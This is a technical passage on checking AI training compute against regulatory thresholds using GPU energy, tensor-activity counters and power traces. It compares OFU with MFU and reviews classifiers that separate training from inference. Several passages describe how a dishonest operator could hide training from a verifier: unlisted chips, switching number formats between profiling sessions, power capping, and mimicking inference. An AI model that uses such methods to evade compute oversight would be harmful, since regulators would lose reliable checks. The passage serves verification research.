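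The power a GPU draws depends partly on the values in the matrices it multiplies. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran one matrix multiplication on an A100 with different values and saw power differ by up to 67 percent. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the corresponding speeds: 19.4 trillion operations per second when the values were all fixed and 18.6 trillion when they were random. The random matrices therefore used about 74 percent more energy for the same number of operations. Random values use more energy because they make many more transistors switch than multiplying the same number repeatedly does.

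On some chips, the data values affect speed more visibly. *ZYFA* (2026) reports that the clock of an AMD MI355X fell from 2.34 GHz to 1.91–1.97 GHz when random bit patterns replaced constants in the same loop. The board's power draw stayed below its 1,400-watt limit throughout, so the limit can't explain the slowdown.

The location of data appears to matter little in the table only because large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times. *TokenJoule* (2026), an energy model for language models, gives 0.70 picojoules for a 16-bit tensor-core operation on an A100 and about 105 for transferring one byte from device memory. When a model generates text for a single user, fetching a two-byte weight for each token therefore uses about 210 picojoules, while the two operations on that weight use 1.4. About 150 users would have to share each fetch before the chip used as much energy on arithmetic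 as on moving weights.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a standard supercomputing benchmark run on H100s at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. The chips drew about 696 watts each, almost their full rating, while performing about 42 trillion operations per second in the 64-bit arithmetic used for scientific computing. The H100's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic is 23 times higher, at 989 trillion. Near-maximum power therefore shows that a chip was working hard, but not how many operations should count toward an AI training threshold.

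### An energy ceiling on operations

Energy is more useful as a limit on how much computation could have taken place. An H100 has a power rating of 700 watts and a peak rate of 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in BF16, the 16-bit format common in training. Dividing the peak rate by the power rating gives about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that ratio, 10^26 FLOP would take about 7.1 × 10^13 joules, or 20 gigawatt-hours (GWh), and the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 2 GWh.

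Real training uses more energy. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that, among the eight-H100 servers measured, the highest average power during training was 7.79 kilowatts, or 974 watts per GPU including the rest of the server. If such servers trained at 40 percent of peak, 10^26 FLOP would take about 68 GWh, not counting cooling. An operator whose meters show 68 GWh had enough energy for a run of that size, but could have used it for something else. Readings far below 20 GWh would give the operator a much better argument that no such run took place.

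That argument rests on several premises:

- The meter covers every chip for the whole period.
- All of the chips are H100s, or have no better ratio of operations to energy. The H200 qualifies, since *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) lists the same 700 watts for it and few differences apart from memory.
- The chips used 16-bit arithmetic. In an 8-bit format the peak rate doubles, so 10^26 operations would take about 10 GWh.
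- No chip did better than its rated ratio.

Power capping can make the last premise false. If the operator lowers the power limit, the chip reduces its clock speed and voltage, and each operation uses less energy. Dividing the peak rate by the maximum power gives the efficiency at full speed, which is lower than the best the chip can reach. If lower voltage improves efficiency by the estimated factor of 1.5, 20 GWh could fall to about 13 GWh, or to about 7 GWh with 8-bit arithmetic as well.

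Some input data can also bring energy per operation below the figure implied by a GPU's data sheet. An A100's ratings of 312 trillion operations per second and 400 watts imply 1.28 picojoules per operation, but the lowest-energy 16-bit case that Kimpson and colleagues measured, a matrix of zeros, took 1.10. Multiplying zeros does no useful training work, but the measurement shows that data-sheet ratings don't set a physical minimum for energy per operation.

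These margins can change the conclusion. Suppose the operator with 10,000 H100s shows that the GPUs used 0.8 GWh in thirty days, an average of 111 watts each. The simple ratio allows at most 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Allowing for 8-bit arithmetic doubles that, and also allowing for a lower voltage raises it to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, so the energy total alone is not enough to show that the operator stayed below it.

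The regulator can recover much of the lost precision by accounting for idle power. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 watts for an idle H100, and at that rate 10,000 idle chips would use 0.52 GWh a month. Subtracting this and recalculating the ratio on the same basis lowers even the generous ceiling to about 5 × 10^24. But idle power varies. The A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested drew 63 to 96 watts with no work running, depending on whether a program had loaded data and how recently the chip had been busy. The regulator should therefore subtract the lowest plausible figure, and only for chips that were switched on.

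The correction is necessary for larger fleets. Without it, the energy that 100,000 idle H100s use in a month would allow for up to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the rated ratio. In such a case, a log of tensor activity gives a much tighter limit if the regulator trusts the log.

An operator can also fit hidden work within the energy of the declared work by using data and number formats that take less energy to process. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that a verifier who has a perfect power meter and knows the declared number format still can't rule out hidden computation comparable to the machine's full declared capacity.

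### The power draw of training and serving

Power might still help to distinguish training from inference if one consistently drew more than the other, and older evidence from Microsoft's cloud suggested that training did. Vercellino and colleagues report that a study by Patel and colleagues found that training came within about 3 percent of the maximum power rating at its peaks, while inference left about 21 percent unused. Training makes thousands of chips start and stop computing together, so their peaks coincide. Individual inference servers can also peak high, but at different times.

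Measurements by Vercellino and colleagues show how easily the order can reverse. They recorded power ten times a second on servers with four H100s and two CPUs, which have a combined rating of 3.52 kilowatts. When the servers ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for inference, power rose with the number of requests and leveled off at 25 requests per second, near 2.8 kilowatts, or about 80 percent of the rating.

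Their training jobs generally drew less power. Training an image generator on 16 servers took 12 to 48 kilowatts, or 0.75 to 3 kilowatts per server, with large swings while the program paused training to generate test images. The researchers also simulated a data center running a mixture of this job and the fine-tuning (further training) of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With every server occupied, it reached 73 percent of its rated power. A simulated data center that only served models reached 80 percent, so using higher power as a sign of training would have identified the wrong one.

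This doesn't mean that serving normally uses more power than training. The fine-tuning job processed one example per GPU at a time and moved data to and from the servers' main memory, and both leave the GPU waiting. A company doing a large training run would try hard to avoid those waits. But the eight-GPU training servers in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* averaged at most 76 percent of their 10.2-kilowatt rating, so even demanding training can fall in the same range as busy serving. The ratings aren't quite comparable, because the 3.52-kilowatt figure leaves out peripherals, but that difference is too small to explain the overlap.

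Power draw during serving also depends on how the operator divides the work. Some companies process incoming prompts on one group of GPUs and generate the answers on another. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes the answer-generating group's power as flat because memory speed limits its work. It also finds that this power stays below the chips' power ceiling for mixture-of-experts models. Power also varies between quiet and busy periods, so no single wattage is typical of inference.

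How power changes over time is a more promising sign of training than average power, and classifiers that look for training use it. In the Rockies measurements, fine-tuning made power fluctuate rapidly as the GPUs alternated between computing and exchanging data, and the fluctuations became more pronounced with more servers. However, serving also produced sudden drops in power. An operator can also change the pattern with ordinary administrative settings. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi lists commands for limiting power, locking the clock speed and smoothing power fluctuations.

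## From tensor-core counters to a total of operations

Total energy use only loosely bounds computation because the energy per operation varies widely. Tensor activity is a more direct measure, since an active tensor core performs a fixed number of operations per cycle in a given number format. A verifier who also knows the clock speed and format can convert a month of tensor-activity readings into a count of all the FLOP the tensor cores executed, useful or not.

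### Two readings and a multiplication

Pedersen and colleagues worked out this calculation for NVIDIA's own clusters, where only about 20 percent of workloads reported how efficiently they used their chips. They call the result Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU).

Tensor activity is the number of tensor-active cycles divided by the number of all cycles. Since each active cycle holds a fixed number of operations, the same ratio approximates the operations executed per cycle divided by the most the chip could execute per cycle. But a chip's advertised peak is a rate per second, and it assumes the maximum clock speed. At three quarters of that speed, a cycle still holds as many operations as before, while a second holds only three quarters as many cycles. The activity reading therefore needs a correction for the clock:

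OFU = tensor activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Multiplying OFU by the peak rate gives FLOP per second. The total for a fleet follows by adding up every row of the log:

executed FLOP = sum over all GPUs and intervals of (OFU × peak rate × length of interval)

The clock correction is large. Pedersen and colleagues sampled an H100's clock a thousand times a second while the chip repeatedly multiplied two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices in BF16. The clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352, because the chip adjusted it to stay within its power and temperature limits. The maximum for this kind of work is 1,830 MHz, so even if the tensor cores had never paused, the chip's OFU would have been 74 percent. A verifier who multiplied tensor activity by the advertised peak without correcting for the clock would have overstated the operations by about a third.

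The figure of 1,830 MHz is easy to get wrong. The SMs of an H100 SXM can run at up to 1,980 MHz, but their tensor cores reach only 1,830 MHz in the formats common in AI (FP8, FP16, BF16 and TF32). NVIDIA's published peak rests on the lower number:

132 SMs × 4,096 FLOP per cycle × 1,830 million cycles per second = 989.4 trillion FLOP per second

DCGM field 113 reports the maximum SM clock, which on an H100 would presumably be 1,980 MHz. A program that divided by that value and multiplied by 989 trillion would get a total about 8 percent too low. For the GB200, which pairs Blackwell GPUs with a CPU, Pedersen and colleagues found no public document that gives a separate tensor clock. They use the ordinary maximum of 2,062 MHz because it reproduces the published peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU.

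A verifier can avoid the question altogether. The maximum clock appears once in OFU, as a divisor, and once in the peak rate, as a factor, so it cancels. The actual clock speed multiplied by the length of an interval is just the number of cycles in it. What remains is simpler:

executed FLOP = tensor-active cycles × number of SMs × FLOP per cycle per SM

DCGM's newer running totals include tensor-active cycles (field 1086), so the difference between two readings a month apart could give the month's count without a record of clock speed. The catalogue does not specify whether the total is an average over the SMs or a sum, which on an H100 would change the answer by a factor of 132. DCGM's total of elapsed cycles should show which it is, since on a busy chip an average would grow by fewer than two billion cycles a second.

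Few operators are likely to have kept these totals. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, the documentation for the program that passes DCGM readings to monitoring databases, lists them as off by default. Tensor activity and the SM clock are on by default, so an operator who kept the default settings would already have the readings OFU requires.

### A thousand H100s for thirty days

Suppose 1,000 H100s average an OFU of 0.40 over thirty days, which is 2.592 million seconds, and work in BF16 throughout. Then

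0.40 × 9.894 × 10^14 × 2.592 × 10^6 × 1,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The verifier has to multiply activity by clock speed in each row before averaging. If a chip spends half the month at 80 percent tensor activity and 1,400 MHz, and the other half idle at 345 MHz, multiplying the month's average activity (40 percent) by its average clock (872 MHz) gives a total 38 percent too low, because the idle hours lower the clock speed applied to the working hours. An operator who provides monthly averages instead of the rows may cause this error unintentionally.

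Each row combines tensor activity averaged over the interval with an SM clock reading taken at a single moment. On a busy H100, the clock can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second, so an operation count calculated from one row can be far off.

Over many rows the snapshots average out. Pedersen and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on a GB200 for 3,000 seconds, recorded both readings every second, and then recalculated OFU using only a fraction of the samples. With one sample every 30 seconds, the result was within 0.22 percentage points of the full record at 95 percent confidence, on an OFU of about 55 percent. They advise against longer intervals, because DCGM averages tensor activity over at most 30 seconds. (Averages read directly through GPM, as in the logs of Wassermann and colleagues, don't have this limit.)

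### The missing number format

The thousand-chip total assumes BF16. In FP8, an 8-bit format, an H100's tensor cores perform twice as many operations per cycle, so the same month of readings would correspond to about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. In TF32, a higher-precision format, the total would be about 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The log could be identical in all three cases because tensor activity counts cycles, whatever the number format. The range is wider on a GB200, where NVFP4, a 4-bit format, has four times the peak rate of BF16.

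For the operator with 10,000 H100s, the number format alone can determine whether a month's total exceeds the European threshold. At an OFU of 25 percent, the average for a large group of NVIDIA's own training jobs, the total is below the threshold in BF16 (6.4 × 10^24 FLOP) and above it in FP8 (1.3 × 10^25 FLOP).

Knowing the format doesn't remove all of the error. Pedersen and colleagues timed large multiplications on a GB200 in several formats and compared the speeds with those that OFU implied:

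| Format | Peak rate relative to TF32 | Speed implied by OFU | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 1.85 | 1.78 |
| FP8 | 4 | 3.51 | 3.27 |
| NVFP4 | 8 | 6.75 | 6.10 |

OFU thus overstated the gain from NVFP4 by about 11 percent. Formats this short need extra scaling factors stored with each block of numbers, which take time to handle. This error is small next to the factor of four between BF16 and NVFP4.

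DCGM only partly separates number formats. Field 1004, the usual tensor-activity reading, covers cycles in which any tensor pipeline was active, according to NVIDIA's older catalogue. Three other fields divide this activity by instruction family: IMMA for integers (1013), HMMA for half precision (1014) and DFMA for double precision (1015). The running totals add a fourth family, DMMA, and NVIDIA's management library, NVML, has the same four. These fields can show that a chip was doing double-precision scientific work. None is specific to BF16, FP8 or NVFP4, and it is unclear from their descriptions which family includes FP8.

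The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, written for a monitoring dashboard, lists an FP8 field under the name QMMA, to be shown "if available". A verifier would need such a field, but the list deserves some caution because it assigns TF32 to the DMMA family, whereas Pedersen and colleagues observed that NVIDIA's matrix library sends some TF32 multiplications to kernels that rely heavily on the half-precision (HMMA) pipeline. A verifier could check more reliably which fields record FP8 work by running a known FP8 load on one of the operator's chips and watching which fields change.

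The hardware can count operations by format. *Number of floating point operations in one HMMA instruction*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, lists counters in the profiler Nsight Compute that record tensor operations separately for BF16 and FP16 inputs, and Pedersen and colleagues used counters of this kind to measure exactly how many operations a multiplication executed. But Nsight Compute examines kernels individually, and it uses the same circuits as DCGM, so an operator has to pause DCGM's profiling readings while it runs. A verifier might ask for brief profiling sessions at random moments and assume that the formats found were typical of the month. That would work only if the operator were honest, because a dishonest one could run FP8 between sessions and switch to BF16 when a session began.

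### A calibration with no model in it

NVIDIA's load generator, which multiplies matrices to test the counters, can be used to check the conversion from activity to operations. In NVIDIA's published sample output, an A100 shows about 93 percent tensor activity while the generator reports about 253 trillion FLOP per second in FP16. DCGM validation was switched off for that run, so the throughput figure doesn't depend on the counter it is meant to check.

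*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists an A100's peak in this format as 312 trillion FLOP per second. Multiplying that by 93 percent gives 290 trillion, which is 15 percent more than the generator achieved. A clock running at about 87 percent of its maximum would account for the gap, and a heavily loaded chip could easily slow down that much. But the sample output doesn't include clock speed, so this is a guess. A verifier repeating the test on an operator's chips should also record the clock speed and check that OFU times the peak rate matches the generator's figure. The tensor test runs in half precision, so FP8 and NVFP4 would need separate tests.

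At 253 trillion FLOP per second, about 15,000 A100s running the generator would execute 10^25 FLOP in a month without any model or data.

### Executed FLOP and model FLOP

Developers usually report a different measure of efficiency, model FLOPs utilization (MFU). It begins with the model and not with the chip. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* takes its version from the paper on PaLM, a 2022 language model from Google, and the number of operations needed to train on one token is

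model FLOP per token = 6N + 12 × L × H × Q × T

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer, Q the size of each head and T the length of the text in tokens. The first term is the familiar 6 FLOP per parameter. The second covers attention, which that rule of thumb leaves out. For GPT-3, with 96 layers, a combined head size of 12,288 and texts of 2,048 tokens, the second term adds less than 3 percent. With texts of 131,072 tokens it would be larger than the first. MFU is then

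MFU = (tokens per second × model FLOP per token) ÷ (number of GPUs × peak rate per GPU)

OFU counts the operations the tensor cores executed, while MFU counts those the model required. Even if both are correct, OFU will normally be higher, for two reasons.

Padding is one reason the hardware may perform more operations than the matrix dimensions require. Multiplying a matrix with M rows and K columns by one with K rows and N columns takes 2 × M × N × K operations. The software divides the result into tiles of a fixed size, and when the dimensions don't fit, it fills the last tiles with zeros and computes them in full. With tiles 128 rows high, a matrix of 1,000 rows is padded to 1,024, which adds 2.4 percent to the work, while one of 130 rows is padded to 256, which nearly doubles it. Newer kernels also group tiles into clusters and round up to a whole number of clusters, so even a matrix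 that fits its tiles exactly may need padding.

Pedersen and colleagues measured the overhead from padding on H100s and GB200s, using square matrices of many sizes. When the dimensions were multiples of 128 and at least 4,096, padding added 2 to 3 percent on average and at most about 9 percent. For large matrices with arbitrary dimensions, it averaged about 5 percent and reached about 12 percent. For matrices with fewer than 512 rows, it could exceed 50 percent, but large training runs rarely use matrices that small.

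The other reason is recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Developers therefore often discard them and recompute them during the backward pass, which is called activation checkpointing. A run that recomputes the whole forward pass executes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, or a third more.

The effect appeared in an NVIDIA training run that used 256 GB200 GPUs to train an 8-billion-parameter model for generating images and video. The training software reported 26 percent MFU, while OFU was 34 percent. The software's formula had left out recomputation, and when the team added it, the reported figure rose to 33 percent. The original 26 percent was arguably the correct MFU, since the strict definition counts only the operations the model requires, which excludes recomputation.

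The European guidelines accept estimates of training compute based on either GPU usage or the model's architecture, and they permit a 30 percent margin of error. In a run with full recomputation, the two estimates can differ by about that much.

### What NVIDIA's tests found

Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on matrix multiplications, for which they could calculate the true utilization from the operations required and the time taken. They ran 500 random multiplications for each of seven combinations of chip and format, 3,500 in all, for five minutes each. The table shows OFU's average error in percentage points, before and after a correction for padding.

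| Chip and format | OFU as calculated | After padding correction |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 |

After the correction, 95 to 100 percent of the multiplications in each group were within 2 points of the truth. A verifier can't expect to do as well, because the correction requires a profile of each multiplication, which an ordinary log doesn't contain. Without it, only 44 percent of the TF32 multiplications on the H100 came within 2 points. The researchers also used a developer's tool to read the counters 10,000 times a second, far more often than DCGM can. But much of the uncorrected error is padding that the chip did execute, so it counts as error only when estimating model FLOP. For executed FLOP, the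 corrected column is the fairer measure of the counters' accuracy.

The second test used 608 real training jobs that 26 researchers at NVIDIA ran on H100s over two weeks in August and September 2025, with between 8 and 5,888 GPUs per job. Pedersen and colleagues calculated MFU from the operation counts reported by the training framework, Megatron-LM. They calculated OFU from DCGM readings taken every 30 seconds, so this test is much closer to what a verifier could do.

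Across all 608 jobs, the correlation between OFU and MFU was only 0.53. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0 percent for OFU and 25.1 percent for MFU, but the two figures for a typical job differed by 6.2 points. Padding should have made the average OFU somewhat higher than the average MFU. The averages matched partly because some of the MFU figures were far too high.

The researchers investigated the jobs with the widest gaps and found two mistakes in how Megatron-LM counted operations. In one group, each job trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs. The model compressed its data from 2,048 dimensions to 512 before passing them to the experts, but the framework counted the experts' work as if they had received all 2,048. A representative job reported 54 percent MFU, which made it appear to be among the most efficient in the fleet, but its OFU was 26 percent.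 Correcting the formula lowered MFU to 18 percent, so the original count of operations was nearly three times too high. The job still executed about 40 percent more operations than the corrected formula predicted, and the paper doesn't fully explain the difference.

The other mistake affected models that mix several kinds of layer. The framework counted every layer as if it combined attention with an ordinary dense layer, and reported an MFU of 24.5 percent when OFU was 15.6 percent. After a correction, it reported about 18 percent for later jobs with a similar design, within one percentage point of OFU.

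The correlation of 0.78 in the paper's abstract excludes 82 jobs with faulty counts. Excluding them is reasonable, since the researchers had found a specific error in the formula. But they found it by looking at the jobs where OFU and MFU disagreed most, and removing such jobs was bound to raise the correlation. This method would have missed a faulty count that happened to agree with OFU. Even among the remaining 526 jobs, OFU and MFU differed by more than 10 points in about one in six.

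The gaps were smaller in large jobs, which matter most to a regulator. The average gap was 12 points for jobs on 16 GPUs and below 5 points for every group of jobs on 768 GPUs or more. Some of these larger-job groups have almost no variation in MFU, so they may consist largely of restarts of the same few runs, which would make them weaker evidence than the same number of separate runs.

Pedersen and colleagues also followed a single large training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs for 711 hours. The run mixed BF16, FP8 and NVFP4, so no single peak rate applied. They calculated an effective peak from the share of operations in each format. If half of the operations were in BF16, at 2,500 trillion FLOP per second, and half in NVFP4, at 10,000 trillion, the effective peak would be 4,000 trillion. This is lower than the simple average of 6,250 trillion because the BF16 half takes four times as long.

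From one moment to the next, OFU and MFU correlated at 0.72. Averaging both measures within each of the run's 174 jobs raised the correlation to 0.977. That is a strong result, but all the jobs trained the same model with the same formula, so it is better evidence that OFU tracks changes in efficiency within a run than that OFU can compare different models. The two measures also agreed to within one point on average, so the high correlation wasn't hiding a large constant error.

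Several times during the run, the team switched to BF16 alone to track down problems. The number of operations per second stayed about the same, but OFU rose because the chips needed more cycles to do the same work in BF16, the slower format. A verifier who saw only the OFU readings might have concluded that the run had sped up. To avoid this mistake, the verifier would need to know the share of operations in each format, which here came from the people running the job.

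### A ceiling for every run at once

A verifier doesn't always need to know what the operations were for. If everything a fleet did in a given period adds up to less than a threshold, then no training run within that total exceeded it either. The argument avoids the hard problem of telling training from other work, but it needs five premises:

1. The record covers every chip the operator could have used.
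2. It covers all the time during which the run could have taken place.
3. The readings are genuine.
4. The conversion to FLOP doesn't understate the operations.
5. The run didn't start from a model trained elsewhere.

Suppose the 10,000 H100s averaged an OFU of 5 percent for thirty days. In BF16 that would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Since the verifier can't be sure of the format, it should assume FP8, the fastest floating-point format on an H100, which gives 2.6 × 10^24. OFU also leaves out the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. These contribute little in normal AI work, because matrix multiplications make up 99.8 percent of the operations in a typical transformer layer, according to the figure Pedersen and colleagues cite. But an operator trying to hide computation might use them, so the verifier should add the most they could have done. In 16-bit arithmetic, which they perform at twice their 32-bit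 rate, that is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP at their full clock speed of 1,980 MHz. The upper bound is then about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 60 percent of the European threshold.

Padding and recomputation make executed FLOP larger than model FLOP, so they raise the ceiling and reduce the operator's margin, but they can't hide a run. Uncertainty about the number format has the same effect if the verifier assumes the fastest format. Compared with assuming BF16, this raises the ceiling by a factor of two on an H100 and a factor of four on a GB200. An operator who finds that too high has a reason to offer evidence of the format it used.

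The thresholds apply to a run's whole length, so one month's ceiling may not be enough to rule out a run that reaches them. If the ceiling is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP every month, the total over two months is 1.2 × 10^25, and the verifier can no longer exclude a run of 10^25 FLOP spread over both. The longer a run could have lasted, the lower the monthly activity has to be to show that it stayed below the threshold.

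Training done elsewhere raises a similar difficulty. An operator could download a model trained by someone else with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and train it for another 2 × 10^24. The model's cumulative training would then exceed 10^25 FLOP, but the operator's own chips would have executed only about a fifth of it. A declaration of where the starting weights came from would help, but GPU readings can't confirm the declaration.

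The weakest premise is that the record covers every chip. A wrong assumption about the number format changes the total by a known factor, which the verifier can allow for, but the error from missing chips has no such limit. About 4,900 unlisted H100s running at 40 percent OFU in FP8 could complete a 10^25 FLOP run within the same thirty days without changing the readings from the 10,000 listed chips. The authenticity of the readings is also a serious weakness, but an inspector can at least test a listed chip.

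The argument is also of little use to the largest operators. A company with 100,000 H100s at 40 percent OFU executes about 10^26 FLOP in BF16, California's threshold, every month, even if it only answers customers' queries. Its total therefore can't clear it, and it has to show what the operations were for.

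## Why activity, power and operation totals do not identify training

When a company is too large to clear itself with a low total, a verifier might look instead for some level of activity, power or throughput that only training produces. There is a simple argument that no such level exists:

1. Activity, power and operation counters record cycles, joules, bytes and multiplications, and nothing about what the results are for.
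2. Training consists almost entirely of operations that other work also performs.
3. Other work can perform those operations just as fast and for just as long.
4. Any level or total that fits a training run therefore also fits some other use of the same chips.

The conclusion applies only to levels and totals, because second-to-second changes in the readings can reveal training. The argument also depends on its third premise, that inference can keep a chip busy. If inference could not, high tensor activity would point to training, even though both workloads consist of matrix multiplications.

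With small exceptions, activity, power and operation counters don't show what a chip is computing. DCGM's double-precision field can show that a chip was not doing ordinary AI training. The values in the matrices also slightly affect power draw, but nobody could work out those values from a power reading.

### The multiplications in a training step

One layer of a language model multiplies a matrix X, with one row per token, by a matrix W of weights. Inference stops there. In training, the backward pass later delivers a matrix G, which has the same shape as the layer's output and describes how the output should change. Two more multiplications follow:

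- output = X × W (forward pass)
- error for the previous layer = G × Wᵀ (backward pass)
- gradient of the weights = Xᵀ × G (backward pass)

The raised T means that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. With M tokens and a d × d weight matrix, each of the three products takes 2Md² FLOP. Each product reads two matrices and writes a third, with the same three sizes every time, so the products also move the same amount of data if all the numbers have the same format. When M and d are both 8,192, one product takes 1.1 trillion FLOP, or about 1.1 milliseconds at an H100's peak 16-bit rate, so even the shortest DCGM reading combines dozens of products into one figure.

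The optimizer update is the one part of training with no counterpart in inference. During the update, the chip reads and rewrites every weight but does very little arithmetic, so memory traffic rises and tensor core activity falls. A detector that tracks the readings closely may be able to pick out this pattern, but a monthly total of operations does not show it.

### Operations per byte of memory traffic

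Engineers have a finer way to describe what a program demands of a chip. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from device memory. The roofline model uses this ratio to predict the fastest a program can run:

highest FLOP per second = the smaller of (peak rate) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

An H100 SXM has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16 and can move about 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from memory, a ratio of about 295 FLOP per byte. Memory bandwidth limits programs that do less arithmetic per byte than this, and arithmetic throughput limits those that do more.

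For the layer just described, with two bytes per number, dividing the operations by the bytes gives

arithmetic intensity = Md ÷ (2M + d)

The table applies this to a layer with d = 8,192.

| Work | Tokens processed together (M) | FLOP per byte | Highest share of peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text for one user | 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Generating text for 32 users | 32 | 32 | 11% |
| Reading one 2,048-token prompt | 2,048 | 1,365 | 100% |
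| Reading four such prompts together | 8,192 | 2,731 | 100% |
| Training on 8,192 tokens | 8,192 | 2,731 | 100% |

A language model must finish one token of its answer before starting the next, so each user contributes only one token at a time. A prompt arrives in full, so the chip can process its tokens together (called prefill), just as it processes a batch of training text. Real generation does somewhat worse than the table suggests, because the chip must fetch stored results for each user's earlier tokens as well as the weights, and it can't share those extra fetches across users.

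Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity could pick out training in practice. On an H100 NVL, a version of the chip with 94 gigabytes of memory, they first measured a range of training jobs in 32-bit arithmetic. Then they ran 286 configurations of work that was not training:

| Work | Configurations | Arithmetic intensity compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt processing, three sizes of GPT-2 | 115 | Almost identical in 32-bit arithmetic |
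| Image recognition, ResNet networks | 95 | Enters the training range as the batch grows |
| Token-by-token generation, two sizes of GPT-2 | 30 | Stays limited by memory |
| Image recognition, vision transformers | 19 | Enters the range with a single image |
| ResNet-50 and GPT-2 in other number formats | 18 | Shifts although the task is the same |
| ResNet-50, forward pass only | 9 | Keeps training's forward computation without the rest |

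Of the 286, 101 (35.3 percent) fell inside the training range. The researchers sought out difficult cases, so this figure doesn't estimate how much ordinary inference a verifier would mistake for training. Their language models were also small, and large developers train in shorter number formats than the study used. But the overlap doesn't depend on GPT-2, because the formula above gives prompts and training text the same intensity whenever the chip processes the same number of tokens together.

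Low intensity is more informative. If 10,000 H100s spent thirty days generating text for 32 users at a time, memory bandwidth would limit them to about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25. A verifier who knows the number format can estimate intensity from tensor activity, clock speed and memory-bandwidth activity. But serving customers also involves processing their prompts, which has high intensity, and some companies do this on separate GPUs. An honest operator would find it hardest to show that those GPUs aren't training.

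Even detectors that use much more detailed data than a monthly average can mistake prompt processing for training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of an H200 and recorded the current about 200,000 times a second while the chip ran a small language model. Kimpson then tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had built from their own recordings. One, which had also learned from examples of disguised training, labeled every five-second window of prompt processing as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4 percent of those windows, but it missed all the training in a run where training and inference shared the chip.

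The classifiers came from recordings made with different equipment, and Kimpson had only about 15 minutes of prompt processing, so the 100 percent figure is weak evidence of how a well-prepared verifier would do. A classifier that Kimpson fitted to data including that recording flagged 4 percent of it. A verifier with recordings of the particular service therefore seems able to avoid the confusion, although testing a classifier on data it was fitted to overstates its accuracy.

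### Three times the compute per token

Rahman and Tajdari think that energy use will eventually reveal training. They argue that training needs three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens because of the backward pass. An operator can move that energy use around or train less, but can't get rid of it without giving up the weight updates.

By the usual rule, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference takes 2, but neither NVML nor DCGM counts tokens. An H100 executing 400 trillion FLOP per second on its share of a 70-billion-parameter model can train on about 950 tokens a second or process about 2,860 prompt tokens a second. Its operation total at the end of the month is the same either way. Its power draw is also roughly the same, because the backward pass makes each token take three times as long rather than tripling the wattage.

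The objection becomes much stronger if the verifier has a token count from another source. Suppose an operator's chips executed 10^25 FLOP in a month, and the operator says it was all used to serve a 70-billion-parameter model. That would mean processing about 71 trillion tokens. If billing records show only 20 trillion, about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP remain unexplained, enough to train the model on 17 trillion tokens. Padding and other overhead would explain some of the gap, but hardly most of it. However, the verifier would then be relying on the billing records and the stated model size, both supplied by the operator, as much as on the GPU readings.

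Rahman and Tajdari also report that power draw helped their classifier distinguish training from inference. They acknowledge that their workloads didn't include serving many users at once, which is how a company would keep its inference chips busy, so power may have helped partly because the inference chips were more lightly loaded than the training chips. The classifier they propose for actual use first separates AI from other work using average power, memory and clock speed. It then distinguishes training from inference without those averages, partly so that an operator can't disguise training by imitating the power or memory levels of inference.

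### What the European Commission counts as training

The discussion so far has treated training as changing a model's weights. A verifier enforcing a law has to use the law's definition, which can include computation that doesn't change weights and exclude some that does.

The European Commission (2025) sets out its counting rules in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. (The law firm Mayer Brown's client note *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another. These are probably slips, since the criteria it describes match the 2025 text, but a provider close to a threshold should check for a revision.) The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Still, according to its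 *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

"Training compute" has two meanings in the annex. For a model without systemic risk, it is the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. This total is used for the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a provider must add up cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training examples generated by a model). If a provider builds a model by merging the weights of several others, the compute used to train those weights also counts.

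The annex also lists computation that a provider need not include:

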